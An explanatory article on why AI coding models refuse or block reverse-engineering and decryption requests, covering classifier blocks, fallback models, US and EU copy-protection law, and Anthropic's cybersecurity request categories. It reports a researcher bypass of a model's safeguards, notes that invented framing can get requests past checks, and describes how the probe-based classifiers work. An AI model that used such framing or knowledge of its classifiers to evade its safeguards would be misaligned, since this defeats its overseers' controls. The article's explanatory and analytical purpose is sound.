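# Why AI models refuse some reverse-engineering and decryption requests, and how framing changes the answer

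## What these requests are, and what can stop them

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program or device functions without its original design. It used to take patient specialists. AI models that read and write code, including Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT and Codex, now do part of it for anyone who asks. Both companies run these models on their own servers, and both stop some requests, including some harmless ones.

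One example of this work is removing advertisements from a smart television's home screen. *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?* (Mehta, 2026) reported that hundreds of people were doing this on Android televisions with Claude Code or Codex, tools in which an AI model writes and runs code for the user. Much of this work barely counts as reverse engineering. For example, CleanYourTV, a tool by a developer known as Gathin, switches the advertisements off without root access (full control of the system software), and one command undoes the change.

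The job is harder if the maker has built the advertisements into the television's system software and locked it. The maker's programmers wrote that software as source code, which is text with meaningful names and explanatory comments. A program called a compiler then turned the source code into a binary, the machine-readable file that ships inside the television, and removed most of the names and all of the comments. Decompilation reconstructs readable source code from the binary, but the result is usually a poor copy. A routine that once had a name like "show banner" now has a number, and somebody has to work out from its behaviour what it is for. Language models are well suited to this guesswork, which is tedious for a person.

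The maker may also have encrypted the software, which means scrambling it with a secret piece of data called a key. Without the key, the file looks like noise, and a decompiler gets nothing useful from it. But the television has to decrypt the software to run it, so the key, or some way of using it, is somewhere inside the set. The owner therefore physically has both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it, but may still have no legal right to do so. In copyright law, bypassing this kind of protection is called circumvention.

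Many other people might want to read the same software. A security tester paid by the maker wants to find flaws before criminals do. A malware analyst has found a malicious app on a set and needs to know what it steals. A repairer wants to revive a model whose maker has gone out of business, a modder wants a different home screen, and an archivist wants the software to still run in thirty years. A pirate wants the keys that protect films on their way to the screen, and an attacker wants a way into every set of that model. All of them start by obtaining the binary and making it readable, and their requests to an AI model could be word for word the same for a long time. People in the field call a capability like this dual use.

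### Four things that users call a refusal

When such a request fails, users tend to report that "Claude refused" or "ChatGPT refused". They use "refused" for four mechanisms, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

The model itself may decline because its developers trained it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI, for instance, trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, including stealing credentials. A trained refusal is written in ordinary prose, often with a reason or an offer of a milder alternative, and the user can reply to it. Inability can look much the same. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) condenses a 2024 taxonomy by von Recum and colleagues that separates refusals based on policy or law, including copyright, from cases where the model lacks the skill or information. A model that gives up on a binary because half the file is missing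 has not refused in the sense used here.

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the conversation and can stop the answer, whatever the main model would have done. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into one that April. Helton had asked Claude Code to pick out interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a common tool for tracking changes to source code. Helton got an error message about "restrictions on violative cyber content", with a link to a form for adjusting the restrictions. The message opened with the statement that Claude Code was "unable to respond to this request", so a newcomer would naturally blame the model.

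Programmers who build on Claude can better tell what stopped a request, because each reply includes a field called stop_reason that records why it ended. According to a table in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the program receives a standard text response if the model itself refuses. If a classifier intervenes, the field contains the word "refusal". A check on the input, partly for copyright, can also block a request and return an error with the code 400. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier block usually includes the name of a policy area, such as "cyber", and a short explanation, and that the response technically counts as a success. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer.

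Anthropic's staff have not always described this distinction the same way. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) also distinguished classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, but they wrote on 9 June 2026, the day the model came out, that both come back marked "refusal". The table is the better guide to current behaviour because it is newer (its sample code names Claude Opus 5.5, a later model). Anyone who counted Claude's refusals in summer 2026 by this field alone may have combined the two mechanisms.

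Fallback lets a conversation continue after a classifier blocks a request, by passing the request to an older or less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch in the chat and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the chat and they can edit the message or send it to the less capable model themselves. Software that uses Claude through the API has no fallback unless its developers set it up. Only a classifier triggers the switch, so a request that the model itself refuses is not automatically sent to a second model.

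A user whose request goes to a fallback model still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one than the first model would have given. That may not matter for a short question, but it might decide whether work on a large binary succeeds. *Fallbacks*, a guide to testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related problem for researchers who measure what models can do. By default, a blocked task typically scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a task the model tried and failed.

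The last mechanism applies to the whole account. In a help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that a series of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, including questions unrelated to security. The user sees a notice about additional safety checks, waits, and then gets either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher measure, temporary loss of access to a model through the developer interface.

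### Wrong blocks and missed ones

A false positive is a legitimate request that a classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and making it more lenient does the opposite.

Even when a classifier works well, most of the people it blocks may be honest users, because they are probably the great majority of those asking. In an invented example, ten out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly blocks one per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks about 100 harmless requests, which make up more than nine in ten of all its blocks.

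*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. The company calls this the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It concedes that users experience the margin as a model refusing reasonable requests. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

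It is harder to tell how often the cybersecurity classifiers block legitimate work, but Anthropic's pricing suggests they do so more often than its classifiers in three other categories. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in the categories where, as of September 2026, it finds its false positive rates lowest: biology, the development of rival AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage.

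### What the model cannot check

Better classifiers would reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because some of the deciding facts are not in the conversation. For example, whether it is right to reverse-engineer a television's software depends on who owns the set, what the maker or the law permits, and what the person plans to do afterwards. The owner can paste in a receipt, but the model cannot verify it with the shop, and even a real receipt would not establish intent.

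In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic writes that professional security testers do many of the same things as attackers, and that the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". At the time, the company chose to block the riskier part of that work for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

AI companies often have little more information about a user than the model does. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to prevent foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users. Permission and intent are harder to verify than nationality, which people can prove with official documents. Permission to take apart a particular device may be recorded only in an email or the small print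 of a licence, and intent isn't documented at all.

So the checks rely on indirect evidence of ownership, such as whether the software arrives as source code or as a binary. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists scanning a binary for vulnerabilities among the requests that may fall back to a weaker model, while scanning source code stays open to everyone. A plausible reason is that people who have the source code are more likely to have written it, or to work for whoever did. This is fairly weak evidence of ownership, because anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of an open project, and the lawful owner of a television normally has only the binary.

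The account's record is another substitute, and Anthropic says it is building "account trust signals" into these safeguards. Its *Cyber Verification Program* checks security professionals more directly, outside the conversation. They submit details of their identity and work and, if approved, meet fewer blocks. Such a scheme can establish who someone is and what they generally do, but not whether a particular file is theirs.

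Everyone else can rely only on what the request itself conveys. Framing here means whatever a request says or implies, truly or falsely, about who is asking, why, and whose property is involved. A user who invents a job or a permission to get past a safeguard is framing the request, but so is an owner who mentions that the television is theirs, or a malware analyst who explains where a suspicious file came from. Leaving out the context also has consequences, since a bare request to break a lock still implies something. Some of the framing also comes from material the user didn't write. Anthropic's classifiers process all of the model's input, including files, web search results and remembered material from earlier chats, and any of it can cause a block.

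An honest user and a liar can describe their purpose in the same words. Giving weight to a stated purpose therefore helps both, but ignoring it takes away the one piece of evidence that most honest users can offer. A safety margin can also block a request without proof of harm. Under Anthropic's approach, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and whether it does depends partly on how the user words it.

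OpenAI tells users that changing the wording of a request does not change whether it is allowed. That is surely right as a statement of the rules, but the same page advises people whose request is allowed to ask for less on a second attempt and to cut any background that does not help explain their goal. This advice makes sense only if wording can change what the system does. In an informal survey, El Touny found a case in which ChatGPT first declined, on safety grounds, to give a user information about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered after the user rephrased the question. This is a single anecdote, and El Touny could not establish the cause, but the plan is a public policy document and the rephrased question gave no more evidence of who was asking.

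## Copy-protection law and the companies' rules on piracy

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, mostly determines whether the owner of a television may decrypt its software. It protects the technical locks on copyrighted works. The older law of copyright infringement protects the works themselves against copying, adaptation and distribution, and a person can break either law without breaking the other.

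### The two bans

Section 1201, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes decrypting an encrypted work without the authority of the copyright owner, who is rarely the device's owner. A measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. That is a lower bar than the word "effectively" suggests, and encryption can meet it even if the key is inside the same device. If software ships without a lock, there is nothing to circumvent, and ordinary copyright law governs decompiling it.

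A second ban forbids anyone to make, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a technology, product or service that meets any one of three tests: its primary purpose is circumvention, it has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention, or the supplier markets it for circumvention. Congress applied this ban to locks on copying as well as locks on access, but banned the act of circumvention only for access locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, a set of explanatory slides, adds that someone who gets past a copying lock to reproduce a work may still infringe copyright. Under a companion section, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each forbidden product or service, without proof of actual loss.

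*The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, a law firm's guide, warns that the ban on the act of circumvention can apply even if the person's final use of the work does not infringe copyright. American courts disagree about this. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), a dispute over garage door remotes, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow it in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so their lawyers have good reason to plan for the stricter reading.

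### Exceptions in the statute

The interoperability exception is the permanent exception in section 1201 closest to ordinary reverse engineering. Interoperability means that programs can exchange information and use what they exchange. A person with a lawful right to use a program may break its lock to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it. The information must not already be readily available to that person, and finding it out must be the sole purpose, so curiosity about how the program works is not enough.

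The exception for encryption research covers people who look for weaknesses in the encryption on copyrighted works. They must have obtained their copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first, and the research must require breaking the encryption. A court also considers whether they work, study or have training in the field, whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and how they published it.

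Security testing requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. Here, too, a court considers what the tester did with the results, for example whether the tester gave them directly to the developer or whether they helped someone infringe copyright or break into a system.

Some of these considerations concern what happens after the researcher bypasses the copy protection. The statute was written for courts, which judge what someone has already done. An AI model that gets a request at the start of a project cannot know how the researcher will publish the findings, and the researcher may not have decided yet.

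### Exemptions that last three years

Every three years the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. The current exemptions, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October 2024, cover 22 classes, from film clips for teaching to the software in 3D printers.

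The repair exemption covers lawfully acquired devices designed mainly for consumers. People may break a lock when necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair the device. Repair means making the device work to its original specifications again. For game consoles, the exemption covers only the optical drive, and the repairer must restore the lock afterwards.

Security researchers may break locks on devices they lawfully acquired, or on other people's systems with the owner's or operator's permission. They must act in good faith, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make such devices or their users safer. The exemption does not protect them from other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

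The exemption for games applies when a publisher shuts down a server that the game must contact before it will start. Someone who lawfully acquired a complete copy may modify it to play at home once the publisher has announced the end of support or the server has been off for six months. Libraries, archives and museums may restore such games for preservation but may not make them available outside their premises. In 2024 they asked for permission to offer remote access, but the Register refused, partly because a market exists for older games.

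Small differences in wording can change what an exemption covers. The smartphone exemption allows people to break a lock to run software they lawfully obtained or to remove software. The smart television exemption lists only the first purpose. An owner who unlocks a television to install a different home screen therefore seems to have a better case than one who unlocks it just to delete the maker's advertising app.

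An exemption can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. From 2021, people with physical disabilities could legally break a lock on a video game to use alternative controllers. The Register thought the case so strong that she recommended that Congress make the exemption permanent. But nobody petitioned to renew it, so it lapsed in October 2024. An AI model trained on older material could easily give a player the wrong answer about whether the exemption still applies.

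In the 2024 round, researchers also asked for an exemption to study harmful outputs of generative AI systems, such as biased or sexually explicit content. The Register refused because she thought their difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research, but that some prompts worded to get past an AI model's safeguards could count as circumvention. The Register's decision leaves that possibility open.

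According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office reviewed 43 petitions to renew exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. It announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices. Kerwin (2026) reported in *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions* that the Librarian first granted that exemption in 2021 and that it will expire in October 2027 unless renewed. Three organizations unsuccessfully opposed its renewal in 2024. This time the office found the opposition substantial enough to treat the exemption as a new proposal, so supporters must supply evidence again.

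That proposal now falls within one of ten classes of new or expanded exemptions under consideration. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The 2024 exemptions apply until the Librarian issues a new rule.

### Fair use and European law

When software has no copy-protection lock, American reverse engineers rely mainly on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement that courts apply case by case. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), the game publisher Accolade had disassembled Sega's games, translating their binaries into low-level instructions that a programmer can read, so that it could make its own games run on Sega's Genesis console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying involved was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the functional parts of the code and no other way to reach them.

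The same court extended this reasoning in Sony v. Connectix (2000). Connectix had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while writing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The court held that this was also fair use, even though the program competed with Sony's console. Neither case decided whether somebody may break an encryption lock. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation, so a person whose copying is fair use may still be liable for breaking the lock.

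The European Union has a written rule instead. Its Software Directive, adopted in 1991 and reissued in 2009, permits a lawful user to decompile a program if that is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The user may decompile only the relevant parts and may not use the results to develop a substantially similar program. The directive voids any licence term that takes this right away. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 seem to allow for such laws, since they forbid customers to decompile or reverse engineer its services "except when these restrictions are prohibited by applicable law".

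A different article of the directive covers error correction, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it broadly in Top System v. Belgian State (2021). Top System had supplied software to Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office. Selor decompiled part of it to disable a faulty function, and Top System sued. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors affecting its operation, without meeting the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires. A contract can regulate how errors are corrected, for instance by making the supplier responsible for maintenance, but it cannot prohibit correction altogether.

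Top System concerned decompilation, so it does not establish a general right to break encryption. The Software Directive also requires member states to act against people who circulate anything whose sole intended purpose is to help remove a program's protection without authorization. This test is narrower than the American one, which covers products primarily designed for that purpose.

### One request, several sets of facts

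In each row of the table below, someone gives an AI model an encrypted file, says it came with a product they bought, and asks for help opening it. Only the surrounding facts change. The answers simplify the law and apply to the United States except in the last row.

| What else is true | May the buyer open the file? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file is a backup of the buyer's own recordings | Yes | The buyer owns the copyright |
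| It is a television's system software, and the buyer wants to run another lawfully obtained app | Yes, under the current exemptions | Smart television exemption |
| It is the same software, but the buyer wants to copy films from a streaming service | No | The exemption excludes unauthorized access to other works |
| It controls a washing machine that has broken down | Yes, if the repair requires it | Repair exemption |
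| It is a game whose login server closed a year ago, and the buyer wants to play at home | Yes | Exemption for abandoned games |
| It is the same game with the server still running, and the buyer dislikes logging in | Probably not | No exemption fits |
| The buyer is writing a program that has to exchange data with the one in the file | Yes, if the necessary information is not readily available | Interoperability exception |
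| The buyer is a Belgian company correcting a fault in the program | Decompiling is lawful within limits; breaking the lock is less clear | Top System ruling |

The model may be able to tell system software from a film, and with web access it could check whether a game's server has closed. But the second and third rows may involve the same file, and only the buyer knows which row applies. A false explanation does not make the act lawful, so someone who promises to install an app and then copies films is still in the third row.

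A model still doesn't have to treat every row as equally likely. Most people with a washing machine's software probably want the machine to work, and the harm is small if the model guesses wrong.

 A file that unlocks a streaming service's films gives much less room for that presumption.

### Whether an exemption protects the supplier

The owner of the broken washing machine may break its lock, but that does not give anyone else the right to supply the means. Under Section 1201, a three-year exemption is no defence to a claim under the supply ban. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) explained in an earlier version of the exemptions that they "apply only to the conduct of circumventing" an access lock. An owner may therefore have the right to make a repair but be unable to find a lawful seller of the tool for it.

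The permanent exceptions go further: people who qualify for the interoperability exception may develop the tools they need and share them with others, solely for interoperability. Security testers may develop and distribute tools for their testing, within limits, and encryption researchers may share theirs with collaborators. A supplier's legal position therefore depends partly on which exception the user relies on, another fact that the request may not include.

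How the supply ban applies to an AI company is unsettled. A court that considered Claude or ChatGPT as a whole would almost certainly find that its primary purpose is not circumvention and that it has plenty of other commercial uses. The company could still fail the marketing test if it advertised the model for breaking copy protection. But the ban also covers a "component, or part thereof", so a court might instead consider a single program the model wrote for a user. If that program only decrypts a protected file, it is hard to dispute that its primary purpose is circumvention, and the company arguably provided it.

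Courts have already applied the ban to code. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes how film studios successfully sued to stop people from posting online code that defeated the encryption on DVDs. That code was available to everybody, whereas a model writes code for one customer at a time, at the customer's direction. It is also unclear who circumvents the protection when an AI agent runs the code itself, because Section 1201 refers to a "person", which could mean the user, the company or both.

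This uncertainty gives a company a reason to refuse help with something its customer may lawfully do, but attributing any particular block to the uncertainty would be a guess. Anthropic's published explanations of its cybersecurity blocks are about attacks on computers and contain little about copyright.

### The companies' written rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy doesn't mention copyright, piracy or digital locks by name, but it prohibits breaking any applicable law, which for American users includes section 1201 and all its exceptions. Another clause bars conduct that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services".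 Read literally, that could cover an owner whose lawful repair breaches a manufacturer's terms of service, but the clause is in a section on fraud and abuse and is probably aimed at other conduct.

The policy's more specific rules on computer security prohibit bypassing security controls without authorization, but permit "security research, testing, or tool development conducted on systems you own or operate" if it complies with the law. Several of these rules depend on authorization from the *system* owner, while Section 1201 depends on the authority of the *copyright* owner. Someone who buys a television owns the system but not the copyright, so the same act can meet the authorization requirement in the security rules and still be unlawful circumvention. The policy does not explain this difference to users, though Anthropic does tell them that being blocked does not by itself mean they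 have violated the policy.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They also want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and to weigh third parties' interests. These principles favour helping a user with a locked washing machine. They are less useful for a locked game, because the buyer owns the copy, the publisher owns the copyright, and both have a reasonable claim to consideration.

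OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The first version, from May 2024, had a rule that the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI illustrated the rule with requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. Mowshowitz objected that the two differ, since lyrics are usually free to read online and the article is not. Both examples are about reproducing text, so they give little guidance on a request to decrypt a file that the user already has.

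The rule was still among the Model Spec's platform-wide rules in February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's follow-up, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It has probably survived since, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change on copyright, though they describe an update on 18 August 2026 that changed the guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things. A single item in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibited both breaking into other people's systems and attempting to infringe their intellectual property. That wording also left open what owners may do with a lock on their own device.

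### Answering within fair use

Some researchers have tried to train models to stay within fair use instead of refusing whenever a request involves a copyrighted work. They worked with legal experts to collect examples of likely infringement, then trained open-weight models to prefer answers that are lawful and useful. For example, a user who asks for a whole song might get a summary and a short quotation.

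This suits lyrics fairly well because the potential infringement is in the answer itself, and the model can control how much it quotes. It suits encrypted files less well because whether the help is lawful depends on the lock, the buyer's purpose and the exemptions in force that year, and shortening the answer changes none of these. A model could still give the information that is lawful in every row of the table, such as what kind of file it is, which exemptions might apply, and whether the maker offers an authorized way to open it.

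## Anthropic's four categories of cyber request

Anthropic built Claude's cybersecurity classifiers around how much the requested help would add to an attacker's abilities, whereas copyright law is concerned with who owns the protected work. In early July 2026, when Fable 5 returned to service after the export controls, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should and should not block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The list describes what Anthropic intends, and the company warns that the classifiers may change as it learns how they behave in practice.

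### Where Anthropic draws the lines

Prohibited use includes writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, and sabotaging power or water supplies through the computers that run them. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block every such request. It argues that such help benefits attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited things. They practise getting past antivirus software, for example, or moving data out of a network to see whether anybody notices. Anthropic still prohibits both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for other Claude models, says prohibited activities have "little to no legitimate defensive application", which is true of ransomware but hardly of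 getting past antivirus software or moving data out of a network.

High-risk dual use includes bypassing a login, developing exploits, and penetration testing, in which a client pays somebody to attack its systems and report the weak points. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, or vulnerability, in a program. Security professionals do all of this routinely, so Anthropic cannot argue, as it does for ransomware, that defenders gain little from it. But an exploit written for a client may be identical to one written for a thief, and a classifier cannot verify who is asking or whether they are authorized. Anthropic therefore blocked exploit development for everyone who used Fable 5. It has since allowed this work on some other models for professional attack teams whose credentials it has checked.

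Low-risk dual use is work that is mainly defensive but could also help an attacker. Examples are listing the computers that an organization exposes to the internet, testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction", so this is probably the hardest category for users to predict.

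Benign use is everyday work that improves security and has almost no potential for abuse, such as fixing a known flaw, reading logs after a break-in, or reverse engineering malware. Anthropic does not intend to block any of it and regards any blocks as probable false positives.

Taking apart a hostile program counts as benign, even though milder-sounding work does not, because the analyst produces an explanation of what the malware does. That explanation is much more useful to the malware's victims than to its author. The file also supplies some of the context that other requests lack, since few people would expect an analyst to get the author's permission.

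Malware analysis can still overlap with prohibited work. Anthropic's prohibited list includes modifying and debugging malware, and an analyst who repairs a damaged sample so it will run in a test environment is arguably doing both. By October 2026, Anthropic listed malware analysis among the tasks for which verified security staff can get looser safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were still blocking unverified analysts.

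The July list has no entry for reverse engineering ordinary software or for decrypting a file that the user owns. Game modding appears only among the topics outside the scope of these classifiers. That does not guarantee an answer, because separate classifiers cover some of those topics. For most other software, the category depends on what the user wants to get from the binary. Suppose someone who wants to remove the advertisements from their television decompiles its software to learn how it stores its settings. Nothing on the list covers that. If the same person, with the same goal, then asks whether the code contains a vulnerability, the request falls under one of the dual-use categories, and a request for an exploit to get past the maker's lock is high-risk.

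Anthropic later relaxed its rule on finding vulnerabilities, but only for source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that searching a binary is more commonly an offensive technique, typical of attackers who have no access to the source code. Anthropic accepts that some people search binaries for innocent reasons, but it bases the rule on who usually asks.

### What attackers can get elsewhere

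Finding vulnerabilities appears in two of the four categories. Anthropic treats it as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find the same flaw, and as high-risk otherwise. The distinction is based on capability gain, or uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model but not without it. If five other models would find a flaw, a block on Fable 5 barely inconveniences an attacker, who can use one of the five, but it delays a defender who relies on Claude. If only Fable 5 could find the flaw, the block may be all that stops the attacker from finding it.

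Anthropic also relies on a long-held view in computer security that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. It does not apply this view to generating exploits automatically. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published vulnerability report or a patch, and a model that did this for them would leave everyone else less time to install the patch.

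Anthropic's own tests show why it worries more about exploits. In one, which it built with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, models had to turn known crashes from an old version of the browser into working exploits. Anthropic ran the test with the safeguards off. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but is available only to vetted organizations, succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

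In another test, the models had to find flaws in open-source software without hints. Mythos 5 found flaws in 80% of the targets, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Opus 4.8 in 38.5%. An attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would therefore have about half of Mythos 5's ability to find flaws but, at least in Firefox, only about a tenth of its ability to exploit them. All three models are Anthropic's, so these figures do not show what an attacker could do with another company's model.

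The same reasoning explains why Anthropic can pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, since an attacker who triggers the fallback gets only help that was already available from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that the classifiers fired so consistently in cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

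Capability gain is a sensible standard, but it is hard to build into a classifier because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. A request to search some code looks the same whether it will turn up a trivial flaw or one that only a top expert would have spotted, which probably explains some of the blocking in the low-risk category. The standard also shifts whenever another company releases a better model. If every company measures its own model against the others, each can cite the rest as a reason to loosen its restrictions.

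Anthropic did not follow the standard strictly in June 2026, when Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

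Anthropic trained its new classifier to block this behaviour, although the capability-gain standard gave little reason to do so. The US government had imposed the export controls after learning of Amazon's report, and Anthropic worked closely with the government on the fix. Reassuring officials probably mattered more than the capability-gain argument.

### Why Fable 5 got a wider margin

Low-risk dual use overlaps heavily with the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. With a wider margin, the system blocks requests on weaker grounds for suspicion. For Opus 5, which uses nearly the same cybersecurity classifier as Fable 5, Anthropic describes a two-stage check. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it processes the text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to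 decide whether to block the conversation.

The margin catches some harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also makes a successful bypass less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary would reach harmful help if there were no margin, but with a wide margin gets help that was probably harmless. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that none of the bypasses reported for Fable 5 had reached the core harmful behaviours.

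Fable 5 got a wider margin than earlier models because a missed harmful request could do more damage. Anthropic estimated that the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company knew the wider margin would block more harmless requests, but accepted this so it could release the model's other abilities widely.

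Anthropic also wanted to release them soon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the biology classifiers initially blocked almost every query, but waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The same reasoning seems to apply to cybersecurity. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. People who wanted Fable 5 for accounting or translation got it sooner, while much of the burden of the conservative safeguards fell on security workers and others who take binaries apart.

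### How many blocks are wrong

Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can work well even if most of the users it blocks are honest. A larger invented example also shows the downside of making the classifier more lenient, which is that it misses more harmful requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 1% of them harmful. A broad classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. The company then narrows the classifier, which now wrongly flags only 0.5% of legitimate requests but catches 80% of harmful ones.

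| Illustrative result | Broad classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocks that hit legitimate users | 84% | 38% |

Narrowing the classifier spares 44,550 legitimate requests and lets through another 1,500 harmful ones, or about 30 legitimate requests spared for each extra harmful one missed. The broad setting is therefore better if a missed harmful request does more than about 30 times as much damage as a wrong block. That is easily true of help with ransomware aimed at a hospital, but probably not of help finding a flaw that any free scanner would detect. No single setting suits both, which is a good argument for sorting requests into categories. Fallback favours the broad setting because it makes a wrong block less damaging.

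Fable 5's real error rate per request was probably far below 5% across all traffic. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including correct blocks and blocks in biology and chemistry. A session often contains many requests, and if a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them at random, about 64% of sessions with 20 requests would contain at least one wrong block. But the average includes all the users who never mentioned security, so a malware analyst can learn very little from it about how often to expect a block.

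Anthropic has a more direct measure of how often its classifiers wrongly block security work. It took a sample of real cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of them each classifier blocked. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The language model could judge only whether a session looked defensive, not whether the user was legitimate.

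### The dispute over broad blocking

The main argument for broad blocking is that wrongly blocking a request does less lasting harm than wrongly allowing one. A wrongly blocked user loses some time or gets a worse answer, and the company can adjust the classifier afterwards, but the company cannot take back an exploit it has already given to an attacker.

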